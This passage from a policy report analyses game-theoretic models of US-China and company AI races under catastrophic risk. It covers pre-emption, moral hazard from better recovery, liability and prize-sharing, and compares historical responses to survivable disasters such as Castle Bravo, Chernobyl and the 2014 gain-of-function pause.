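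Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, varied who competes with whom. When a few players had many more connections than the rest, unsafe play became much less common than when everyone competed on equal terms. That might help in an industry with many firms, but it offers less hope for a race between two states.

### Whether better recovery encourages more risk

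If low values of *q* favour racing, work that lowers *q* could make rivals race. Economists call this moral hazard, which means that people take more risks when something protects them from the consequences.

Suppose *q* is 4 percent in the illustration. Racing is worth about 28, so both countries prefer restraint. Engineers then find better ways to shut down rogue systems and halve *q* to 2 percent. Racing is now worth about 32, so both prefer to race and accept a 20 percent chance of a failure. They are better off by their own calculations, but those calculations don't include harm to countries that had no say in the decision.

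The effect can be strong enough to cancel the benefit. Armstrong and colleagues didn't include recovery in their model, but it is easy to add. If a disaster leaves each team with an average value of *u* instead of 0, the safety level they choose becomes *μ*(1 − *u*)/(*en*). When every disaster is terminal, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 0.8 choose a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20 percent chance of a terminal disaster.

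Now suppose that half of all disasters are recoverable, and that a recoverable one leaves each team with half the value of winning. The teams lower their safety to 0.6. Disasters become twice as likely, but only half are terminal, so the chance of a terminal disaster is still 20 percent. The teams' average payoff falls slightly, from 0.60 to 0.55, because each reduces safety to keep up with the other. If nine disasters in ten are recoverable, safety falls further, to 0.44, but the chance of a terminal disaster drops to about 6 percent. Small improvements in recovery might therefore leave the chance of a terminal disaster unchanged, even if large ones remove most of it.

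Another reply to the moral-hazard argument is that better recovery can't draw countries into a race they have already joined. If both countries are racing and *q* is 2 percent, halving *q* simply halves the chance of a terminal failure.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives a more general answer because its model distinguishes between two kinds of safety improvement. In the model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at its own steady pace. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. They can race at full speed or advance only as fast as safety research allows. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

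If the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only stable outcome when each side responds to the current state of the race. At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint are stable. At high risk, permanent racing is no longer stable. Only terminal disasters count towards this risk, so better recovery lowers it and favours racing, which is consistent with the moral-hazard argument. Faster safety research, by contrast, favours restraint, because it lets the companies advance more quickly without danger, so they give up less by holding back.

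For example, suppose profits grow by 20 percent a year if both companies race, and safety research can keep up with AI development at half of full speed. Restraint then lowers that growth by 10 percentage points. If the yearly risk of disaster from racing is constant, racing pays more than restraint only if that risk is below about 10 percent. If safety research can keep up with 80 percent of full speed, that threshold falls to 4 percent. But Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as AI can.

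Emergency shutdown systems mostly make failures less severe, while alignment research can let developers safely go faster. Both are useful, but a government that funds only shutdown systems may encourage the risk-taking it is trying to protect against.

People may also respond less to danger than these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a version of Han's race. Unsafe moves were one and a half times as fast but carried a growing risk of a personal setback, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. By the formula above, players should race at 60 percent and play safe at 90. Yet there was no significant difference between those two groups, and people often chose unsafe moves even at 90 percent. Both a rival's unsafe move and falling behind made people more likely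 to choose an unsafe move.

The level of risk didn't drive these players' choices. If governments behave the same way, improving recovery might not encourage much extra racing, but a higher risk might not slow them down much either. Governments may behave differently from volunteers in a game, though, because they have more time to think and far more to lose.

Rules that apply to every competitor can reduce the moral hazard directly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing through the last stage before AI surpasses human experts in every field. In the baseline, they devote 5 percent of their computing power to safety and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Requiring each to devote 25 percent cuts that chance to about 54 percent, even though the race continues. Setting the same limit on how much computing power each company uses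 to make AI more capable, at the level that is best for the companies as a group, cuts it to about 4 percent.

The 75 percent figure is an assumption taken from a scenario, so the difference between the two policies' results is more informative than either result alone. The difference is large because each company still has a strong incentive to hurry when it spends more on safety, whereas a common limit stops any company from gaining by hurrying.

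## Does evidence of danger reduce the incentive to deploy before a rival?

Evidence of danger does little to deter a state that is certain its rival will deploy if it doesn't, because the rival's failure would hurt both. It does much more to deter a state that thinks its rival might also wait. Expecting to survive a failure can make a state willing to let its rival go first, but it also makes breaking a joint pause more tempting.

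The models in the previous section mostly compared racing with mutual restraint. But when a race is nearly over, a state may believe it can only deploy first or let its rival do so. Deploying early to stop a rival from being first is called pre-emption.

### Why a shared disaster may not deter

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025, revised 2026), the finance researcher David Tan models two states that are close to deploying AGI. The state that deploys first, the leader, pays an entry cost *I*. With probability *π* its system is aligned and it wins a prize worth *V*. Otherwise there is a disaster, which costs each state *D*. The follower, which held back, gets none of the prize but suffers the same disaster. Their expected payoffs are:

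Leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*

A state decides whether to go first by subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's. Both payoffs include the expected harm from the disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, so it cancels. The advantage of leading is therefore *πV* − *I*, which does not depend on the size of the disaster.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, entry costs 10, the chance of alignment is 80 percent and a disaster costs each state 1,000. The leader's expected payoff is 80 − 200 − 10 = −130, and the follower's is −200. Leading is better by 70, so both states race to deploy, even though each would be better off if neither did.

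Tan calls the conditions that produce this result the "suicide region". In the example, leading is better than following if the prize is worth more than 12.5, but the leader expects to gain from deploying only if the prize is worth more than 262.5. Between those values, a state deploys at an expected loss because it expects to lose more by waiting.

An incident could convince both states that a disaster would be worse than they had thought. If *D* doubles to 2,000, the leader expects −330 and the follower −400, so leading is still better by 70. The suicide region gets larger, because the prize would now have to exceed 512.5 for deployment to be worthwhile in itself.

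An incident could also convince them that a disaster is more likely. If *π*, the chance of alignment, falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the leader's expected payoff is −350 and the follower's is −400, so leading is still better by 50. The advantage has shrunk only because the leader is less likely to win the prize, and it would not disappear until *π* fell below 0.1.

Tan therefore predicts that a limited disaster, even a "Chernobyl moment", won't decisively affect the race unless it also changes the payoffs. Tan's examples include a trading system that sets off a worldwide financial crash and a system that balances an electricity grid by cutting power to hospitals. Either would show that AI can go badly wrong without making it safer to come second.

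In Tan's account, nuclear deterrence differs because the threat of retaliation also restrains the enemy, so a state that holds back from a first strike survives. Waiting is then worth about zero, and the harm from a disaster counts only against attacking. With the same numbers, striking first would be worth −130, and a larger *D* would lower that further. Nobody can retaliate in the same way against an AI deployment that has given its owner dominance.

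*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about companies, using a different model in which they divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

### How a warning can speed up a state that trusts itself

Many people who build AI think they are more careful than their rivals. If a state believes this, letting the rival go first means accepting a higher chance of disaster. The advantage of leading becomes

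*π*(self)*V* − *I* + *D*[*π*(self) − *π*(rival)]

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". It brings the cost of disaster back into the decision, but as a reason to hurry.

Suppose a state gives itself an 80 percent chance of deploying an aligned system and gives its rival 75 percent. With the other numbers unchanged, the advantage of leading is 120, of which 50 is the saviour premium. An incident that doubles the expected cost of disaster raises the advantage to 170. An incident in the rival's laboratory might instead make the state lower its estimate for itself to 70 percent and for the rival to 50 percent. The advantage then rises from 120 to 260, even though the state is less confident in its own system.

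The effect depends on whose safety the incident calls into doubt. If the state lowers its safety estimates for both itself and its rival by ten points, the advantage of leading falls slightly, from 120 to 110. If the failure happens in the state's own laboratory, and the state now rates its own safety at 65 percent and its rival's at 75, leading becomes worse than following by 45. So Tan's warning that a scare may accelerate the race holds if the state still thinks itself safer and the scare either raises *D* or widens the safety gap. The incidents of 2026 mainly involved American models, which by this logic gives the United States more reason to doubt its own safety than to speed up. In practice, though, a government may find it easier to believe that a foreign laboratory would have done worse.

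Rendall and colleagues describe how, in 2024, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner used the danger of misalignment as an argument for racing. He wanted the United States to build a healthy lead so that it could use part of it for safety work at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes both that the United States would use its lead that way and that China would not start a preventive war first.

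The two fears often occur together. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in one essay that AI could escape human control and that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. The saviour argument makes people reluctant to slow down alone, but it doesn't always lead them to demand more speed, since Amodei was arguing for a slower pace.

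### What survivable failures change

In Tan's model, a disaster hurts both states equally and ends the contest, but a recoverable failure might hurt them unequally and let the contest continue. The following extension is an illustration and does not come from Tan's paper or any other published model.

Let *q* again be the terminal share. A terminal failure still costs each state *D*, so that part cancels as before. In a recoverable failure, the racer (the state that deployed first) suffers more harm than the follower by an amount *Δh*. The follower also gains *W*, the value of a second chance to win while the racer is recovering. The advantage of leading is then

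*πV* − *I* − (1 − *π*)(1 − *q*)(*Δh* + *W*)

Suppose the chance of alignment is only 30 percent, the racer's extra harm is 30 and the follower's second chance is worth 40. If every failure is terminal, the last term of the formula is zero, and leading is better by 20. If only a fifth of failures are terminal, leading is worse by 19.2, so each state would rather let the other go first. With these numbers, waiting is better whenever *q*, the share of failures that are terminal, is below about 59 percent.

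In this version, evidence of danger can deter a state from leading, because a state that expects to survive its rival's mistake has a reason to let the rival lead instead. When *q* is 0.2, leading is better by 27.6 if the chance of alignment is 60 percent, but following becomes better once that chance falls below about 42 percent. If every failure were terminal, the chance would have to fall below 10 percent before following became better.

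This depends heavily on what happens after the recovery, because the racer may get a second chance too. If that chance is worth *K*, the bracket becomes *Δh* + *W* − *K*, and recoverable failures favour waiting only if the racer's extra harm (*Δh*) plus the value of the follower's second chance (*W*) is greater than *K*.

| After a recoverable failure | *Δh* | *W* | *K* | Advantage of leading (*q* = 0.2) |
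|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racer drops out and the follower gets a second chance | 30 | 40 | 0 | −19.2 |
| Both get an equally good second chance | 30 | 40 | 40 | +3.2 |
| The racer recovers and keeps its lead | 30 | 0 | 40 | +25.6 |

The chance of alignment is 30 percent throughout. If all failures were terminal, the advantage of going first would be 20. The advantage is larger if failures are survivable and the racer keeps its lead. A leader that expects to recover quickly can treat its first failure as a damaging trial run for its next attempt.

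For the United States and China, whether evidence of danger reduces the incentive to deploy first may depend on what the failure damages. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, estimates that the United States is only a few months ahead in research but has about nine times as much computing power for AI, a lead of several years. A year-long halt to American research after a failure could let China take the lead there, but the United States would still have most of the world's computing power when it resumed, unless containing the failure had destroyed its data centres. If China failed first, the United States would be very well placed to use its second chance. The United States may therefore have more reason to let China deploy first than China has to let the United States deploy first.

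Following can be better than leading and still be a bad outcome. Suppose the leader loses 50 in a recoverable failure and the follower loses 20. In the example with *q* at 0.2, the follower's expected payoff is about −129 and the leader's is −148. Both would do much better if neither deployed.

### Whether the rival would deploy anyway

Tan's comparison leaves out the possibility that the rival also waits, because the follower's payoff assumes that the leader deploys. Tan defends this assumption by saying that the model covers a race already under way, unlike the RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states can still choose mutual restraint.

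The incentive to go first depends on how likely the rival is to deploy if the state waits. Call this probability *ρ*, and suppose both states get a payoff of 0 if neither deploys. In the original example, going first is worth −130 and waiting is worth −200*ρ*, so going first is better only if the state thinks its rival is more than 65 percent likely to deploy.

An incident raises that threshold. If *π* falls to 0.6, going first is worth −350 and waiting −400*ρ*, so the state has to be more than 87.5 percent sure. If the cost of a disaster doubles instead, it has to be more than 82.5 percent sure. The disaster cancels completely only if the rival is certain to deploy. (The saviour premium works in the opposite direction. A state that puts its own chance of alignment at 70 percent and its rival's at 50 would go first if the rival was more than 48 percent likely to deploy.)

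Rivals may not be so determined to race. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States, though they think it may start trying if Americans insist that a race is under way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise argue that one country's racing makes its opponents more likely to race. If they are right, a state that races to get ahead of a rival is partly creating the threat it is responding to.

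*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, considers a race in which both sides can wait. If the chance of disaster is high enough, the race becomes a stag hunt, another name for the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. Both sides would rather pause, but each will build if it expects the other to.

In the essay, a pause is stable once the chance of disaster exceeds *V*/(*V* + *D*), where *V* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm from a disaster. This threshold is 50 percent if a disaster is as bad as winning is good, and 10 percent if it is nine times as bad. With Tan's payoffs, including the entry cost, it is about 8 percent. In the original example, both states rush at a 20 percent chance of failure. That is above the threshold, so a joint pause would also be stable if they could arrange one.

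Commenters objected that leaders might value winning much more than the essay assumes, for instance because superintelligence could let them live far longer. Placing a higher value on winning would raise the threshold.

Recoverable failures would also raise the expected payoff from breaking a joint pause, as in the RAND model. With a 20 percent chance of failure and every failure terminal, a state that broke the pause would expect −130. If four failures in five were recoverable, and each of those meant a loss of 50 for the racer, it would expect +22 and have a reason to break the pause. Believing that failures are recoverable can therefore persuade a state to abandon a pause, although it can also persuade a state to let its rival go first. Which effect matters more depends on whether a pause is available. The previous section's 3 percent threshold can't be used to decide this, because it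 is based on comparing both states racing with neither racing.

A pause also requires each side to know what the other is doing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies whose research increases the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both their profits. Once a company stops, it can't restart. When the risk is high, each company prefers to stop if and only if its rival does. If each can immediately see the other stop, neither continues past the point where the yearly risk of disaster equals the yearly profit growth it could get by continuing alone. A company that stops at that point knows its rival will see this and stop too.

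Suppose continuing would raise profits by 15 percent a year. The companies might carry on at a 10 percent yearly risk of disaster, but an incident that raised their estimate to 20 percent would make both stop. The risk of disaster affects each company's choice here because one company's decision to stop changes what the other does.

Delay and distrust can undo this. If news of a stop travels too slowly, racing for ever can become self-enforcing. If each company is also unsure whether its rival is the sort that never stops, there are three possible situations:

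- With little trust, both race until disaster strikes.
- With moderate trust, they might stop at once or race to ruin.
- With high trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race for ever.

Better monitoring doesn't always help when trust between the two companies is moderate. It can lead each company to wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, which may prevent either from stopping first. Early stopping becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

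Company leaders have described much the same problem. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join it. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better but thought it would be very hard to enforce such an agreement.

### Whether the winner takes everything at once

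Tan makes the strong assumption that the leader wins everything. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. They also cite others who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. If these views are right, a nuclear-armed follower would keep its independence and perhaps catch up.

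But the incentive to deploy first can persist even when the follower gets a large share of the prize. If that share is *S*, the advantage of leading is (1 − 2*S*)*πV* − *I*. In the original example, a follower that gets 30 percent still does worse than the leader by 22. The advantage of leading disappears when the follower's share reaches about 44 percent.

Tan's numbers may even understate the fear of coming second. The paper describes the follower losing its sovereignty, but assigns the follower a payoff of zero if the leader's system is aligned. If that payoff were −100 instead, the advantage of leading would rise from 70 to 150. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials could tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

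The assumption of a single, decisive deployment is also doubtful. Root models the path to AGI as a series of interactions between the United States and China, which seems closer to how companies release AI. In a series, a state can see how its rival responds to an incident before deciding its next step. It can also punish a rival that breaks a pause, which is impossible if the first deployment decides the outcome.

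### Why danger can slow a race that is still going on

Evidence of danger matters much more in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) than in Tan's model. In the previous section's example, safety research could keep up with development at half of full speed, and racing was better for both companies than restraint only when the yearly risk was below about 10 percent. Below that level, no agreement to slow down would last.

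The risk must be higher to make a company slow down alone. Suppose a racing company in that example adds 30 percent a year to its own profits but loses 10 percent to its rival's progress, which gives the 20 percent yearly growth.

Suppose one company is slightly ahead and expects its rival to race whatever happens. If the leader slows to the safe pace, it gives up 15 points of its own growth, half of the 30, but is safe until the rival catches up. The rival takes its 10 percent either way. If the yearly risk is above 15 percent, slowing down is worthwhile even though the rival will keep racing, so permanent racing stops being stable. Between 10 and 15 percent, the companies might either race or slow down together.

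In this example, an incident that raised the estimated risk from 8 to 12 percent would make mutual restraint possible, and a rise from 12 to 16 percent would rule out permanent racing. Neither change would make much difference in Tan's model. The results differ because a leading company in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can reduce the danger by slowing down, at least until its rival catches up, and a company that falls behind loses profits but is not destroyed. In Tan's model, both states are ready to deploy at any moment.

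Which model fits better may depend on how close the rival is. Tan accepts that a leader could concentrate on safety if it had reliable evidence that its rival could not deploy for a long time. Parrack estimates that the American research lead is only a few months, so that period could be short.

Warnings can also come too late in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. If AI is already far ahead of safety research, waiting for safety to catch up means a long period of lost growth and continued risk, and the companies may prefer to keep racing. Secrecy also makes restraint harder. Suppose a company can hide a new model for six months, and safety research advances at half the full speed of AI development. The company could then gain the equivalent of three months' full-speed development on a rival that kept to the safe pace. At intermediate risk, restraint lasts only if the time a model can stay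 hidden is short enough. To shorten it, Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators such as METR monitor progress inside the companies.

If only one failure in five were terminal and the rest did the companies no harm, the yearly chance of a failure would have to be about 50 percent for the terminal risk to reach the lower threshold of 10 percent. A frightening but survivable incident could leave the estimated chance of a failure well below 50 percent.

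### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. The first is liability, which penalizes the leader but not the follower, so the penalty doesn't cancel when the two payoffs are compared. The second is sharing the prize, which makes coming second less frightening.

With a penalty *P* for a failed deployment, the advantage of leading in the original example is 70 − 0.2*P*. A penalty of 350 is enough to remove it. If the chance of alignment falls to 60 percent, 125 is enough, because the leader is now more likely to incur the penalty. Liability therefore makes evidence of danger matter again. A recoverable failure that hurts the racer more than its rival has the same effect without an imposed penalty, since *Δh* enters the calculation in the same way as *P*.

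Tan proposes a penalty of 2*D*, or 2,000 in the example, which is much more than 350. A disaster harms each of the two states by *D*, so this penalty would make a leader weigh the harm to both, whatever the prize is worth. Tan admits that nobody could put up twice the cost of global ruin. The proposal is more practical for severe but survivable failures because *D* is limited, and even a partial penalty helps.

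Nobody could collect the penalty after a terminal disaster, so Tan would have developers deposit the money in advance, in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond. They would lose it if they deployed a system without an independent safety certificate, even if the system did not fail. This is stricter than Tan's formula, which charges the penalty only after a failure. In the example, a deposit of 70 would be enough to deter a state that was certain to lose it by deploying early.

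Liability may suit companies better than states, since no authority can easily hold a deposit from the United States or China and refuse to return it. Tan also concedes that a leader might accept the penalty in exchange for dominance. Penalties may deter less than the formula implies, since players in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han often took risks even though only they bore the setbacks, as they would a penalty.

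Tan suggests a "windfall clause", an agreement to share the profits of successful AI. With an equal split, neither state gains anything by going first, so each can weigh the danger of deployment without pressure to race. States would wait as long as their joint interest requires if the share were (1 − *π*)*D*/[*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*], or about 49 percent in the example. This share rises with *D*, so the more dangerous the technology is, the more equally the states have to divide its benefits.

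An agreement to share the prize works only if both states believe, before either has won, that the winner will keep it. If AGI gave its owner complete dominance, the loser would have no way to enforce the agreement. Such an agreement is more credible if the winner's advantage is limited, but then the incentive to rush is weaker to begin with.

Tan also supports monitoring but warns that it could be dangerous near the end of a race. A state can take its time if monitoring shows that its rival is years away, but a lagging state that learns its rival is about to deploy could rush out an unsafe system in self-defence. Tan therefore wants an agreement on sharing the prize to accompany any monitoring.

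## Have states slowed down after survivable disasters with other technologies?

States have sometimes slowed down after a disaster they survived, but rarely for long when slowing down might have helped a rival. More often they have agreed on safety rules or ways to warn one another, and continued with the technology. The clearest joint halt between military rivals, a pause in nuclear testing, lasted less than three years. Longer halts have mostly involved technologies that a country could give up without giving an enemy an advantage.

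Not every agreement slows a technology down. A halt stops an activity, at least for a time, while a safety rule changes how people carry it out. A hotline or a duty to report accidents changes only what governments tell each other. The table sorts the main cases by what happened to the pace of the technology.

| Effect on pace | Event | Delay before action | What governments did | What happened next |
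|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting halt | Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | Two years | Agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible | Use of the chemicals almost ended |
| Temporary halt | US laboratory accidents, 2014 | Four months | The US paused funding for some virus research | Funding resumed in 2017 with extra review |
| Temporary halt | Castle Bravo nuclear test, 1954 | Over four years | Three nuclear powers paused testing in 1958 | Testing resumed in 1961, faster than before |
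| New limits, no slowdown | Castle Bravo and the Cuban missile crisis | Nine years after Bravo, nine months after Cuba | The same three powers banned all but underground tests in 1963 | Testing continued underground |
| Slowdown in one country | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Within a year | The US tightened safety rules | Companies cancelled many planned reactors |
| Communication only | Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Eight months | The US and Soviet Union set up a hotline | The arms race continued |
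| Communication only | Chernobyl, 1986 | Five months | Agreed to report accidents and help each other | Even Chernobyl's other reactors restarted |
| No slowdown | Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, 1979 | No action | The Soviet Union denied the cause | Its weapons programme continued |

### Nuclear testing after Castle Bravo

The Castle Bravo test is probably the closest Cold War parallel to a recoverable loss of control. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and it exploded with about two and a half times the force its designers had predicted. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) compares the blast to a thousand Hiroshima bombs. Radioactive dust fell on 236 people on nearby atolls and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and one crew member later died.

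The United States didn't slow down. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* recounts that India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing within weeks, but the Americans continued their series of tests. President Dwight Eisenhower liked the idea of a pause, partly because he thought it would improve his country's image. In May 1954 he complained that "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." But the Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon insisted that testing kept the United States ahead of the Soviet Union, and he was reluctant to overrule them. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, the number of tests worldwide rose every year after the accident, from 16 in 1954 to 116 in 1958.

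The halt in nuclear testing came only after the Soviet Union announced, at the end of March 1958, that it was stopping its own tests, which put pressure on the United States to do the same. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out whether secret tests could be detected. They concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons, and smaller ones in the atmosphere. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did too.

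None of the three countries tested a weapon in 1959 or 1960. (France, which hadn't joined the pause, carried out its first three tests in 1960.) So rivals can stop together during an arms race, even without a treaty. But this pause changed the timing of the tests more than their number. All three countries carried out last-minute tests before it began, and after it ended there were 71 tests in 1961 and a record 178 in 1962. From 1958 to 1962, including the two years without tests by the three countries, the world averaged 74 tests a year, compared with 55 in 1957.

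Burr and Montford attribute the collapse of the pause to pressure for testing on both sides. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and President John F. Kennedy followed with underground tests about two weeks later. That October, the Soviet Union set off the largest bomb ever tested, more than three times as powerful as Castle Bravo.

The two sides also never agreed on how to verify a permanent ban. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, which might be earthquakes or secret tests. The US lowered its demand from 20 visits a year to eight or ten, and Kennedy would have considered five or six. Khrushchev would accept only two or three. He later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

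In August 1963 the three powers settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Neither superpower had to give up much. *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, says that Kennedy proposed this partial ban once a comprehensive one looked unattainable, and that the Soviets accepted it because they were convinced that their programme could continue underground. America's military chiefs approved the treaty after Kennedy's government met their conditions, including some on further testing.

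The treaty was a success for public health because it ended American, Soviet and British tests in the open air, but it did not slow the arms race. Countries carried out an average of 67 nuclear tests a year from 1964 to 1970, up from 49 a year between 1954 and 1958. About 70 percent of all nuclear tests took place after 1963. Burr and Montford argue that the treaty helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine.

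It is also hard to know how much of this to credit to Castle Bravo. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* says the disaster helped spark the movement that led to the treaty. But by 1963 the American and Soviet governments also wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. The Americans worried most about China and the Soviets about West Germany, neither of which could build a bomb at the time of Castle Bravo.

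### The Cuban missile crisis and the hotline

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. This was a near miss rather than an accident with a new technology, but it frightened both governments far more than Castle Bravo had, and they acted faster. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow so that their leaders could communicate quickly in a crisis, and the test ban followed in August.

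The hotline made war by misunderstanding less likely, but it placed no limit on weapons. The Soviet arsenal grew from roughly 3,000 warheads at the time of the crisis to about 40,000 in 1986. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to cap their long-range missiles in 1972, almost ten years after the crisis.

Each small Cold War agreement may well have made the next one easier. The hotline and the test ban came first, then the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, then the missile limits. This offers less hope for a technology that could become much more dangerous in two years. The Cold War rivals had a decade to build on their first steps, and even then they only limited the growth of their arsenals.

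### Accidents at nuclear power stations

Slowdowns have lasted longer in civilian nuclear power, although they mostly happened one country at a time. On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident released very little radiation and nobody died immediately, but about 140,000 people left the area. American regulators tightened their rules on training and emergency planning, and the industry set up its own body to inspect plants. Companies cancelled many planned reactors in the early 1980s, and regulators approved no new commercial reactors until 2012.

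The accident was only one cause of the slowdown. Orders for American reactors had already collapsed in the mid-1970s as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. The new rules then raised costs further. Other governments studied the accident, and some changed their training and emergency plans, but they signed no treaty in response.

After a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, countries had negotiated two conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body for nuclear energy. One requires a government to tell other countries about an accident whose radiation could cross its borders, and the other arranges emergency help.

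These conventions left every country free to run and build reactors as before, though they did show that a disaster can bring rivals together, as people often point out. The Soviet Union restarted the three undamaged reactors at Chernobyl, and Ukraine didn't shut down the last of them until December 2000.

Some countries did give up nuclear power. Italians voted against it in 1987, and the country closed its remaining plants. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, Germany decided to close all of its reactors, while other governments agreed only on a non-binding plan to improve safety. Closing reactors was expensive, but a country could replace the electricity, for example with gas plants, without falling behind in an arms race. A government might think that it would fall behind if it stopped developing its most advanced AI.

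### A hidden weapons programme and an open research pause

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union had joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, so admitting the leak would have meant admitting that it had broken the treaty. Officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but had no way under the convention to inspect the site.

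The Soviet programme carried on and grew after the accident. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union built a much larger anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, acknowledged the military's role only in 1992, 13 years after the accident. An American-led team of scientists then found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

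The United States responded very differently to much milder accidents in 2014. That summer, government laboratories mishandled live anthrax and bird flu samples, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. Nobody died, but in October the government stopped funding new "gain-of-function" research on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. In these experiments, scientists give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals, to study how a pandemic might start.

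Although the accidents had not involved gain-of-function experiments, they strengthened the position of scientists who had argued for years that such work was too risky and who already had a proposal. The pause was also easy to impose because the government funded the research. It lasted until December 2017, when officials replaced it with a special review of risky projects. By early 2019, reviewers had approved two bird flu projects of the kind that had caused the original controversy.

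COVID-19 was far deadlier than the 2014 accidents, which killed nobody, but the response was slower. President Donald Trump, who blames the pandemic on a laboratory leak, ordered another pause on dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began. Scientists and governments still disagreed about whether a laboratory had been involved, whereas everyone knew where the 2014 accidents had happened and who was responsible.

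### When a warning leads to an international agreement

One comparison of past crises, written for people who work on AI policy, examines when a warning shot leads to an international agreement. It covers Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19, and treats the SARS and Ebola outbreaks as warnings before COVID-19. These cases are well documented, come up often in debates about AI, and ended in very different amounts of cooperation. The comparison uses short histories rather than a statistical test, and draws on the political scientist John Kingdon's theory that policy changes when an undeniable problem, a workable solution and favourable politics come together.

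Five conditions seemed to help:

- People could clearly identify the cause. Radiation from Chernobyl led straight back to a Soviet reactor, while the origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute.
- The harm crossed borders. At Three Mile Island it didn't, and other governments treated the accident as an American problem.
- The countries that mattered had compatible interests.
- Somebody already had a solution that governments could adopt.
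- A trusted institution could bring rivals together. The Soviet Union already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had both nuclear experts and lawyers who could draft a treaty.

The response to ozone depletion is the best example of the value of preparation. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful sunlight. Industry resisted regulation for a decade. When scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, the United Nations Environment Programme had already done preparatory work for a treaty, and the chemical company DuPont had profitable substitutes. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and have since phased out 98 percent of the chemicals it covers, compared with 1990 levels.

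In December 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, countries agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty, which took them more than three years to finish. The treaty has no direct means of enforcement, and the United States stayed out. Worldwide harm and an existing international body, the World Health Organization, were not enough to produce a quick, enforceable agreement that included the United States.

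The comparison has four main cases and its five conditions overlap, so it can't establish which conditions matter most. Its writers call it a rough map. Castle Bravo, which is outside the sample, offers a partial check. The cause was obvious and the harm had crossed borders within days, yet more than four years passed before the pause in testing began. It began within months once the Soviets had stopped testing and scientists had proposed a monitoring system. This fits the idea that compatible interests and a ready solution matter at least as much as the shock.

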